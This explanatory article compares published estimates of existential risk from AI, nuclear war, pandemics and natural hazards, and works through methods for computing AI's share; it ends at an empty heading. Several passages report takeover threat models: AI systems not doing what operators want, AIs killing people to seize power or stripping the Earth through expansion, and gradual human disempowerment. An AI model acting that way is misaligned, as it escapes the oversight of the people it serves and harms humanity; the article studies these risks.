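# How AI ranks against nuclear war, pandemics and other existential risks in published estimates

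## What a risk budget is and how a share of it is worked out

A risk budget is a list of hazards, each with a probability that it destroys humanity or its long-term prospects within a set period. Most budgets also give a total. They usually cover artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, engineered and natural pandemics, and natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, over a century or the years left until 2100. The best-known budget comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the risk from AI over the next hundred years at about one in ten and the total at about one in six. Others come from polls. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the guesses of people at an Oxford conference on the subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts).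 *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The institute put similar questions to a standing panel in 2026.

People draw up risk budgets because they have to choose between hazards. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, argue that nobody can set priorities, or weigh a technology that lowers one risk while raising another, without numbers. The forum essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* considers whether Ord's table should change where people work and give money. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate what scientific progress is worth once its dangers are counted against it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Ord's estimates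 to calculate that delaying superintelligent AI by one year would lower the risk from AI by about 1% and add only about 0.0001% of natural risk.

Most published risk budgets rank AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, though not always of mass death, and specialists dispute the ranking. It depends partly on evidence about the hazards and partly on how the risks are counted, which is easier to check.

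### The outcomes

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts these catastrophes by the kind of future they lock in: extinction, which leaves no humans; unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive but permanently lose civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value.

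A catastrophe is existential only if humanity can't recover from it. If civilisation collapsed everywhere and the survivors rebuilt it, that would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, makes the same distinction. "Global catastrophe" has no single precise definition, according to the review article *Extinction of the human species*, so forecasters have to pick a threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute counts any event that kills more than 10% of people within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. In its 2022 tournament, it also counted a fall in the world population to below 5,000 as extinction.

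Estimates depend heavily on the outcome chosen. Sandberg and Bostrom asked for the probability, before 2100, of one million deaths, one billion deaths and extinction. For the worst natural pandemic, the median answers were 60%, 5% and 0.05%.

Philosophers also disagree about what "potential" means. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys definitions that judge an event by how history turns out afterwards or by the prospects at the time, and that measure the loss in potential or in expected value. If a nuclear war halved the chance of a good future without ruling one out, the expected value of the future would drop sharply, but humanity's potential might remain intact. People could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to count that war in an existential risk budget.

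### Bostrom's catalogue of 2002

*Existential Risks* (2002), an early catalogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as one that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. It sorts these risks into four groups: "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (humanity survives but never develops past some limit), "shrieks" (an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a sliver of what was possible) and "whimpers" (an advanced civilisation slowly loses everything of value).

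Bostrom tried to list the scenarios within each group in rough order of likelihood. Among the bangs, he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, in which self-replicating microscopic machines consume or poison the biosphere. Nuclear holocaust came second, followed by the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, just ahead of a genetically engineered germ. Natural disease and asteroids were near the bottom. He offered the order as a starting point for discussion rather than a firm claim.

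Bostrom's ranking is not a risk budget, because it gives no percentage for any individual hazard. His only figure is for the total. He thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and he attached no date to that. The missing percentages matter particularly for AI, because flawed superintelligence appears twice, once among the bangs and again as the second entry among the shrieks. Ranks can't be added, so the two entries can't be combined into a single one for AI.

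### Degrees of belief

The numbers in a risk budget are degrees of belief, meaning how strongly a person who has looked at the evidence expects the event. Nobody can check the probability of human extinction through repeated trials, the way anyone can roll a die to see how often it lands on six. Beard and colleagues collected 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard and found that the degree-of-belief reading of probability dominates the field.

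Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know it could not have, but Bostrom argues that the test still carried an existential risk, because the people deciding had to act on what they knew at the time.

For some hazards, the estimated probability is based on how often they have happened. Geologists can count craters, for example, and Bostrom cites an estimate that a body a kilometre or more across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. There is no such record for AI. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for estimating "P(doom)", the nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and estimates depend on each person's view of matters such as how soon advanced AI will arrive and how hard it is to control.

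Estimates that use the same method can still differ widely. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that influenza research sets off a pandemic. Both multiply the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it escapes containment, but the results differ by a factor of more than 10 million.

Ord warns that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so if two risks differ by less than a factor of nine, their true order could be the reverse. The essay on his estimates calls even that margin of error surprisingly narrow for such a topic. He publishes the numbers anyway, and explains in *The precipice* that he would "love to be pinned down", because critics can't correct a vague claim.

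### From years to centuries, and from lines to a total

Budgets use different periods, so comparing them takes a conversion. Let h be the probability of catastrophe in any one year, and suppose it stays the same every year (a constant hazard). The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h. The chance of getting through a hundred in a row is (1 − h)^100. The probability of catastrophe within the century is what remains:

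P = 1 − (1 − h)^100

A yearly risk of 0.01% compounds to just under 1% over a century, and 0.1% a year compounds to 9.5%. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) gives the same 9.5% figure for the 0.1% yearly chance of extinction assumed in the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. Multiplying the yearly risk by 100 is close enough for small risks but not for large ones, since 1% a year compounds to 63% over a century, not 100%.

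An estimate for a shorter period can also be converted to a full century, which can bring two budgets closer together. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave nuclear war a 0.074% chance of causing extinction by 2100, which was 78 years away. At the same yearly rate, that is about 0.095% over a century, almost the same as Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war, though Ord also counts collapse and dystopia. This conversion is reasonable for a hazard like war, where the risk is similar from year to year. It makes much less sense for a danger concentrated in the years when a new technology arrives, as many people think the danger from AI is.

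Turning separate hazards into a total works in the same way. If the hazards are independent, so that one happening does not alter the chance of another, humanity has to survive all of them, and the survival chances multiply:

Total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If one hazard has a 20% chance of striking and another has a 10% chance, the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. Adding the two gives 30% because it double-counts the 2% of cases in which both would have struck.

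Whether to multiply or add the lines of a risk budget depends on what each line means. If 20% is the chance that AI would destroy humanity if nothing else did so first, multiplying is right. If it is the chance that AI will be what destroys humanity, the lines can be added, because humanity can go extinct only once. Bostrom's 2002 paper adds the disaster probabilities and subtracts the sum from one to get the chance of success. People answering a survey could have either meaning in mind.

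### Why medians do not add up

Polls bring a further complication. Pollsters usually report the median, the answer of the person in the middle, separately for each question, and the person in the middle changes from one question to the next. Take three invented respondents, each of whom adds their own lines correctly:

| Respondent | AI | Nuclear war | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 1% | 11% |
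| B | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 11% |

The medians for the individual risks sum to 2%, but the median total is 11%, even though nobody has made a mistake. Averages would have been consistent (4% and 4%, making 8%), but a single extreme answer can shift an average a lot, which is why pollsters avoid using them.

In the 2008 survey, the median estimate for the total risk of extinction was 19%. The survey lists "all wars" and "all nuclear wars" separately, although the first includes the second. If nuclear wars are left out to avoid counting them twice, the other seven estimates add up to 16.6%, or 15.6% by the multiplication rule. Some of the shortfall may come from the effect shown in the table, and some probably comes from hazards missing from the list, since respondents wrote in several of their own, including totalitarian world government and climate disasters.

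The gap between the summed medians and the median total is wider in the 2022 tournament. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the superforecasters' median extinction risks by 2100: 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war, 0.012% for biological causes and 0.0043% for hazards that humans do not cause. These add up to 0.47%, but the median total, which forecasters gave in answer to a separate question, was 1%. The effect in the three-respondent example probably cannot explain all of this. It depends on A and B worrying about different hazards, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high figures for one hazard tended to give high figures for the others. If every forecaster held the same rank on every question, the same person would give the median each time and the medians would add up exactly.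 So part of the difference is likely to be risk that forecasters thought existed but that none of the four categories covered.

### Three ways to work out AI's share

AI's share is the part of a budget's total probability that belongs to AI. There are three natural ways to compute it. One can divide the AI line by the stated total, or divide it by the sum of all the lines. Or one can ask how far the total would fall if the risk from AI vanished, and express that fall as a fraction of the total. Here is an invented budget with AI at 20%, war at 10%, the two independent and the total therefore 28%:

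| Method | Calculation for AI | AI's share | War's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line ÷ stated total | 20 ÷ 28 | 71% | 36% |
| Line ÷ sum of lines | 20 ÷ 30 | 67% | 33% |
| Fall in total if the hazard vanished | (28 − 10) ÷ 28 | 64% | 29% |

Only the middle row adds up to 100%. The top row adds up to 107% because cases in which both hazards would strike count towards each of them. The bottom row adds up to 93% because those cases count towards neither, since removing one hazard would still leave the other to destroy humanity. The bottom row is the most useful for deciding how much to spend on AI safety, because it measures how much of the total risk that spending could remove. In general, removing the AI risk lowers the total risk by the AI line multiplied by the chance of surviving everything else, so AI safety work is worth a little more in a world that is otherwise safer.

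The three methods give nearly the same share when the risks are small. If the risk from AI is 2% and the risk from nuclear war is 1%, AI's share is 67.1%, 66.7% or 66.4%, depending on the method. If each risk is 50%, AI's share is 67%, 50% or 33%.

In published polls, the larger difference comes from whether AI's risk is divided by the stated total or by the sum of the estimates for each risk. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI by their median total of 1% gives a share of 38%, while dividing it by the 0.47% sum gives 81%. Both calculations are correct and use the same answers, but only the second makes AI the majority of the risk. In the 2008 survey the two shares are closer, at 26% and 30%, and AI tied with nanotechnology weapons for the highest estimate, at 5%.

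The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) avoids this mismatch by dividing each panelist's estimate of AI risk by the same person's estimate of total risk, then taking the median of those shares. For global catastrophe this century, the median expert share is 67% if AI advances rapidly and roughly 30% if it advances slowly.

The method based on removal is ambiguous, because removing the risk from AI is different from removing AI. Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence, though dangerous, could help humanity survive other hazards, for instance by speeding up defences against nanotechnology. On that view, a world that never built advanced AI would avoid the risk from AI but face higher risks from some other sources.

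All three methods treat every existential catastrophe as equally bad, so the hazards differ only in probability. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk* defends this as a fair approximation, since the difference between extinction and permanent collapse is small compared with the loss either would cause. It makes an exception for hazards that could lead to a future of enormous, lasting suffering, which deserve more weight than their probability alone would give them because such a future would be far worse than extinction. It also makes an exception for technologies such as AI that add to the total risk but can also bring humanity closer to its potential.

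## Toby Ord's table, line by line

Ord's table in *The precipice* lists eleven kinds of hazard, each with his estimate of the probability that it causes an existential catastrophe in the hundred years from 2020. He gives these probabilities as odds. The table below converts them to percentages, and its last column divides each probability by the sum of all eleven.

| Hazard | Ord's odds | Probability | Share of the summed lines |
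| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% | 52.7% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 17.6% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 17.6% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% | 10.5% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
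| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | about 0 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001% | about 0 |
| Sum of the lines | | 19.0% | 100% |
| Ord's stated total | 1 in 6 | 16.7% | |

The first four lines account for 98% of the summed risk, and two of them, "other" and "unforeseen", are catch-alls. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird, a researcher who worked with Convergence Analysis, lists the hazards Ord put under "other" as dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. The unforeseen line covers dangers that nobody has identified yet. Aird was surprised that Ord rated "other" 20 times as high as nuclear war and "unforeseen" 33 times as high. He also notes that none of the policy recommendations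 at the back of Ord's book deals specifically with any of the five "other" hazards. Without the two catch-alls, AI would account for 73% of the summed risk.

Ord has much better evidence for some lines than for others. His estimates for natural hazards rest on humanity's track record. In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said that *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99^2000, or about one in 500 million. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century, it would have been 82%. The argument also covers undiscovered natural hazards. Aird (2020), a database of published risk estimates, includes a 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall that uses the same reasoning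 to put the yearly chance of natural extinction almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, or about 0.7% per century.

The track record is a weaker guide to collapse or dystopia than to extinction. It is also a poor guide to natural pandemics, because air travel has changed how diseases spread. Ord leaves these pandemics out of his total for natural risk.

No such record exists for the human-made hazards. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his figure for natural ones. He told Wiblin and colleagues that this is because natural germs evolve to spread, and killing the host helps them only if it helps them spread, whereas a weapons programme or a murderous cult could set out to kill everyone. He got his AI figure by multiplying two judgements, an even chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a one in five chance that they then lose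 control of their future.

### AI's share of Ord's total

The lines add up to 19.0%, but 1 in 6 is 16.7%. About half of the gap is double counting and the other half is rounding. Multiplying the chances of survival, as for any independent hazards, gives:

0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.822

The total risk is then 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6. The plain sum is 1 in 5.3, which rounds to 1 in 5. Ord's stated total therefore fits the multiplication rule better than addition, but the individual estimates are too heavily rounded to prove which he used.

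| Method | Calculation | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI line ÷ stated total | 10 ÷ 16.7 | 60% |
| AI line ÷ independent combination | 10 ÷ 17.8 | 56% |
| AI line ÷ sum of lines | 10 ÷ 19.0 | 53% |
| Fall in total if AI risk vanished | (17.8 − 8.7) ÷ 17.8 | 51% |

The 60% figure needs the most care because "1 in 6" could stand for anything from 1 in 5.5 to 1 in 6.5, which would put AI's share anywhere from 55% to 65%. Calculating every hazard's share this way also gives a sum of 114%. In the last row, removing the AI risk lowers the total by only 9.1 points, because the other risks still combine to 8.7%. "Just over half" is a fair summary of all four.

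The total also depends on Ord's assumption that humanity will recognise these dangers and act on them. He thinks the risk would be about twice as high if people carried on as usual. Forecasts that don't make the same assumption may not be directly comparable with his table.

### How far the lines could be off

Ord says his numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". His threefold margin of error puts AI between 3.3% and 30%, engineered pandemics between 1.1% and 10%, and nuclear war between 0.03% and 0.3%. Within those ranges, engineered pandemics could rank above AI, but nuclear war and climate change could not, because AI's lowest figure is still 11 times the highest figure for either.

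AI's share of the total risk is much less certain than its rank. If Ord's estimate for AI is three times too low and all his others are three times too high, AI makes up 91% of the sum of the estimates. If the AI estimate is three times too high and the others are three times too low, it makes up 11%.

Aird finds this margin too narrow. He suggests, half in jest, that the estimates could be 10 to 50 times too high or too low, and says more seriously that it may be right to remain unsure even of the order of magnitude. If Ord's AI estimate were ten times too high and his nuclear estimate ten times too low, the two risks would tie at 1%. His 1 in 10 for AI could also be 100 times too high, but it can't be more than 10 times too low, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

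A commenter on Aird's essay suggested that Ord's narrow margin, a "factor of 3", may simply describe his rounding. Rounding a number to the nearest power of ten can shift it by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2. This explanation fits his estimates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, but not those of 1 in 30 or 1 in 50. If the commenter is right, the margin doesn't show how wrong Ord thinks he could be.

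Aird's other objection is that Ord doesn't explain what "unaligned AI" includes. He lists five possibilities:

- AI systems that don't try to do what their operators want
- systems that try but make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that faithfully obey a malicious or power-hungry operator
- systems that follow the values people think they have, when those aren't the values they would hold on reflection
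- systems with no goals of their own that cause danger as a side effect, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy

Ord's chapter concentrates on the first item on the list. It also mentions a slow handover of power to AI and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems, which he calls "other threats". The 1 in 10 might cover the whole list or only part of it. If it covers only part, the rest might be negligible, or significant but missing from the table. Aird suspects that the first four items all matter, so in that last case he would be more worried than 1 in 10 suggests.

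A dictatorship that used obedient AI to hold on to power forever could be counted under unaligned AI or under the dystopias in the "other" line, and the choice affects the shares. If the whole "other" line were counted as AI risk, AI's share of the sum would rise from 53% to 63%. Someone drawing up a budget can avoid the problem by listing the scenarios each line covers.

### Ord's review in 2024

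In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed four of the biggest risks. He judged that the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up. For pandemics and AI, he saw changes in both directions. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of the risks had changed by that much.

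Ord pointed to two changes that lower the existential risk from climate change, much of which lay in the extreme cases. Greenhouse gas emissions are heading for a level between the lower two of the four standard scenarios, well short of the worst one, on which many of the direst predictions depend. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, had also narrowed its estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The likely range used to be 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance of something higher. It is now 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95% chance of less than 5°C. Ord notes that people lowered the first risk by acting, while the second had always been smaller than was thought.

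On nuclear war, Ord cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching expiry, in February 2026, of New START, the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also left the field. Ord thought arsenals would most likely grow. That could weaken part of his reason for choosing 1 in 1,000, which was that nobody knew of a way for a war with the existing arsenals to cause extinction.

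On pandemics, Ord was encouraged that scientists had developed several Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. He was also hopeful about sequencing that can detect unknown germs and about cleaner indoor air. But governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and language models were making it easier to learn how to engineer a pathogen. He also complained that scientists were still making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, which he described as one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had worried him most when he wrote the book. In the 2020 interview, he had said that not much of the risk came from such work. Both statements are consistent with his estimate of 1 in 30, so readers can infer little of his reasoning from the number alone.

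Ord listed three changes for AI. He rated the move from game-playing agents to language models as mixed. Language models have learned a great deal about human values from text and are not agents by nature, so the scenario he concentrated on in his book does not apply to them directly. But he expected people to build powerful agents out of them, and developers have since done so. He rated the race between the largest technology companies as bad and new attention from governments as good.

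### The Global Challenges budget of 2015

Global Challenges' *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, came out five years before Ord's book and covers similar hazards at two levels of severity. An "infinite impact" is the end of all human life, or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery. An "infinite threshold" is a lesser disaster that could set off a chain of events leading to an infinite impact. Infinite impact is close to Ord's existential catastrophe, but it leaves out a dystopia in which civilisation survives.

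| Hazard | Ord (2020) | Infinite impact (2015) | Infinite threshold (2015) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 10% | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Engineered pandemics / synthetic biology | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Unforeseen / unknown | 3.3% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology | within "other" | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% | 5% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.01% over 200 years | 5% over 200 years |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | no estimate | 0.5% |
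| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 5% |
| Supervolcano | 0.01% | 0.00003% | 0.002% |
| Asteroid | 0.0001% | 0.00013% | 0.01% |

Pamlin and Armstrong found no usable estimates for their other two risks, a collapse of the global economic and political system and bad global government in the future.

The two sets of estimates nearly agree about asteroids, for which astronomers have plenty of data, but they differ by a factor of 20 on nuclear war and more than 300 on engineered disease. Excluding AI, the 2015 probabilities of infinite impact add up to only 0.135%. AI is therefore the largest risk in the 2015 estimates if its probability is above 0.1%, the figure for unknown risks, and it makes up more than half of the total if its probability is above 0.135%. Across the range given for AI, its share of the total runs from zero to 99%.

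AI makes up a smaller share of the threshold column. The other entries there add up to about 22%, so even at 10% AI would be less than a third of the total. Pamlin and Armstrong gave AI the same range in both columns because they expected an AI that could cause the lesser disaster to be able to cause the greater one too.

Global Challenges calls its figures placeholders, and its AI figure is among the least well supported. The endnote for that figure cites the 2008 conference survey and a 2013 blog post that collected opinions. Pamlin and Armstrong warn that the existing estimates came from a small group that included many people with a passion for AI. The figure for unknown risks relies only on the 2008 survey.

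The budget came before Ord's, but the two are not fully independent. Armstrong and Ord both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Ord is among the contributors thanked in the report. The survey behind the AI line came from the same institute. The 10% at the top of the 2015 range therefore only weakly confirms Ord's 10%.

### MacAskill's figures and Aird's database

The philosopher William MacAskill, who worked with Ord to start the effective altruism movement, gives a lower estimate for AI. The forum essay *My take on What We Owe the Future* quotes an endnote from his 2022 book that puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at around 3%. He adds that most of the risk comes from scenarios involving a hot or cold war between great powers, which Ord's table does not list separately. The essay calls 3% too low.

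Aird's database includes an earlier estimate from MacAskill, who in an interview around 2020 put existential risk this century from all causes at 1%. He later put the risk from AI alone at 3%, so he must have raised his total. He has since told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he takes seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years and that AI is now "the really big thing to focus on". Those remarks suggest that the 3% is out of date.

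Aird compiled the database so that Ord's figures would not stand alone. By May 2020 its estimates of the existential risk from AI ran from 0.05% to 50%, a thousandfold range. The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris gave about 5%, 10% and 50%, though they were not all estimating the same thing. James Fodor gave the 0.05% estimate in a direct reply to Ord, and counted only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. He also put the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. Fodor warned readers not to take either number very seriously, but his estimate for AI is still 250 times his estimate for engineered pandemics, while Ord's is only three times as high.

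Aird also converted eight estimates of the total risk to a common period of a century. Their average is 18.2% and their median 17.6%, very close to Ord's 1 in 6. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the eight is Ord's own and they range from about 1% to 51%. The highest, from the astronomer Martin Rees, is about whether the present civilisation survives, not whether humans go extinct.

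Some of the database's entries are also wrong. It lists 0.0001% for synthetic biology and 0.5% for unknown risks, but Global Challenges gives 0.01% and 0.1%. It also lists 0.5% as the probability of an infinite impact from ecological catastrophe, but Pamlin and Armstrong gave that number for the threshold and had no estimate for the impact. Aird marks all of these entries as ones whose source he had not properly read, so it is safer to check the original before copying a figure.

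Aird warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's numbers and talked at length. None of the sets of estimates compared with Ord's table here is therefore a fully independent check on it. The database's best candidate for an outside view is a 2017 survey of researchers who had published at two large machine learning conferences. They gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, with extinction as an example. But that figure covers only AI, so it can't be used to rank AI against war or disease.

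## Choosing the outcome to count

Ord's table covers existential catastrophes, but most polls are about deaths. The choice of outcome changes the order of the hazards as well as the size of the estimates. Respondents to the 2008 survey and the superforecasters of 2022 both ranked AI first or tied for first as a cause of extinction, but they thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause mass death.

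### One survey, three levels of severity

The table gives the median answers from Sandberg and Bostrom's informal 2008 survey, for disasters before 2100 at all three levels of severity. The last column is the extinction figure divided by the figure for a billion deaths.

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
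| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| All causes | | | 19% | |

AI ranks seventh of the eight risks when the outcome counted is a million deaths, and ties with natural pandemics for fifth when it is a billion. For extinction, it ties with nanotechnology weapons for first. AI rises because the other estimates fall much more steeply as the outcome gets worse. AI's estimate is 10% for a million deaths and 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction, while the estimate for wars falls from 98% to 4%.

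The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the question for wars and AI was about everyone killed up to 2100, while the question for pandemics was about the single biggest outbreak. Ten wars with 100 million deaths each would count as a billion deaths, but two pandemics with 600 million each would not. This raises war relative to pandemics in the middle column.

Sandberg and Bostrom also left blank answers out of the medians, although they thought some blanks might have meant zero. People who thought a hazard could not kill everyone may well have left the extinction box blank, which would raise the extinction medians. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution.

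### The conversion ratio

The last column of the table is the conversion ratio, the probability of extinction from a hazard divided by the probability of global catastrophe from it. A billion deaths, about 15% of the people alive in 2008, stands in for global catastrophe here. The ratio estimates how often a disaster that kills a large part of humanity goes on to kill the rest. Rearranged, it splits an extinction estimate into two judgements:

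extinction probability = catastrophe probability × conversion ratio

In 2008 the median estimate for extinction, divided by the median estimate for a billion deaths, was 100% for AI, 20% for engineered pandemics, 10% for nuclear war and 1% for natural pandemics. Because these are ratios of medians, the 100% for AI doesn't show that everyone thought an AI disaster that killed a billion people would cause extinction. For example, if three people give AI a 20%, 5% and 1% chance of killing a billion people, and a 5%, 5% and 0.01% chance of causing extinction, both medians are 5% and the ratio is 100%. The three people's own ratios are 25%, 100% and 1%, with a median of 25%.

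The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave much lower ratios. The figures below are their medians for 2100, which Hadshar lists, and use the Forecasting Research Institute's 10% threshold for global catastrophe.

| Hazard | Global catastrophe | Extinction | Conversion ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
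| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.18% |

The two groups agree closely on how the hazards compare, except for engineered disease. AI's ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk is 10 times that of nuclear war in the 2008 survey and 9.6 times in the 2022 tournament. It is about 100 times that of natural pandemics in both. The ratio for engineered disease fell from a fifth of AI's to a fourteenth. The tournament's AI specialists gave AI a 12% chance of causing a global catastrophe and a 3% chance of causing extinction, a ratio of 25%.

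AI ranks first for extinction largely because of this ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. If AI had the same ratio as nuclear war, its extinction risk would be 0.04%, about half the nuclear figure. AI ranks above nuclear war if its ratio is above 3.5% (0.074 ÷ 2.13). In the 2008 numbers, it ranks above nuclear war if its ratio is above 20%, and above engineered pandemics if its ratio is above 40%.

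Anyone who wants to dispute AI's rank can therefore question either the chance that AI causes a disaster or the chance that such a disaster leaves no survivors. Some of the tournament's teams questioned the second, arguing that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them. Others replied that an AI might kill these people without seeking them out, by using up resources they need to survive or by making the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of its own projects.

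### Outcomes that leave people alive

An existential risk budget also counts futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their world. This makes the figure for AI much larger, because an AI that took over might not kill everyone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of extinction given a takeover at around 25%. On that estimate, counting every takeover makes the figure for AI about four times as large as counting only those that end in extinction.

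The 25% comes mainly from three sources. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15%, because AIs building at enormous scale might boil the oceans or strip the planet for material. Another 4% or so comes from AIs that actively want to kill people. Most of the rest comes from the takeover itself, since killing people could make it easier to seize or keep power. The estimate isn't higher because keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough.

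One reader of the notes accepted the logic but put the chance that an AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10–15%, compared with about 85% in the notes. If the reader's figure is right, most takeovers would end in extinction, and counting the takeovers that people survive would raise the figure for AI much less.

War or disease could cause a permanent loss that leaves people alive only if it led to a collapse from which the survivors never rebuilt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes two routes for AI, one through a catastrophe and one in which people gradually lose the ability to decide their own future. The gradual route requires no mass death, so an estimate that counts only deaths would miss it.

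The superforecasters' numbers allow a rough estimate of the effect. If their 0.38% estimate for extinction caused by AI grew fourfold, it would be about 1.5%. Their estimate for nuclear war would have to reach 0.3% to grow by the same factor. About 7% of nuclear wars that killed a tenth of humanity would then have to end in extinction or permanent collapse, compared with the 1.9% that end in extinction on their figures. This calculation mixes estimates from different people and assumes that every extinction caused by AI follows a takeover. The disagreement would be about how often civilisation recovers from a nuclear war, and someone who thinks recovery would be rare should also raise the nuclear estimate by a lot.

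Other evidence also suggests that the estimated risk from AI rises when outcomes besides extinction are counted. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) looks at past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, such as the spread of humans among other species, the growth of governments and corporations, and earlier inventions that people feared. Averaged in different ways, these comparisons suggest a 0.03–4% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070, and that AI would control 16–26% of the resources humans now have. Freitas-Groff expects the existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, to lie somewhere between the two ranges. The gap between them is only a loose guide to how much the wider outcome adds, because the second range is partly a share of resources rather than a probability, and AI could control resources in ways that benefit people.

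The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks examining each other's arguments. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The institute also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The worried group's answer was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

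The worried group's figure doubled and the sceptics' grew 250-fold. The institute changed both the outcome and the period, so nobody can tell exactly how much each contributed. The longer period probably explains much of the sceptics' rise, because their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

### Objections to counting them with extinction

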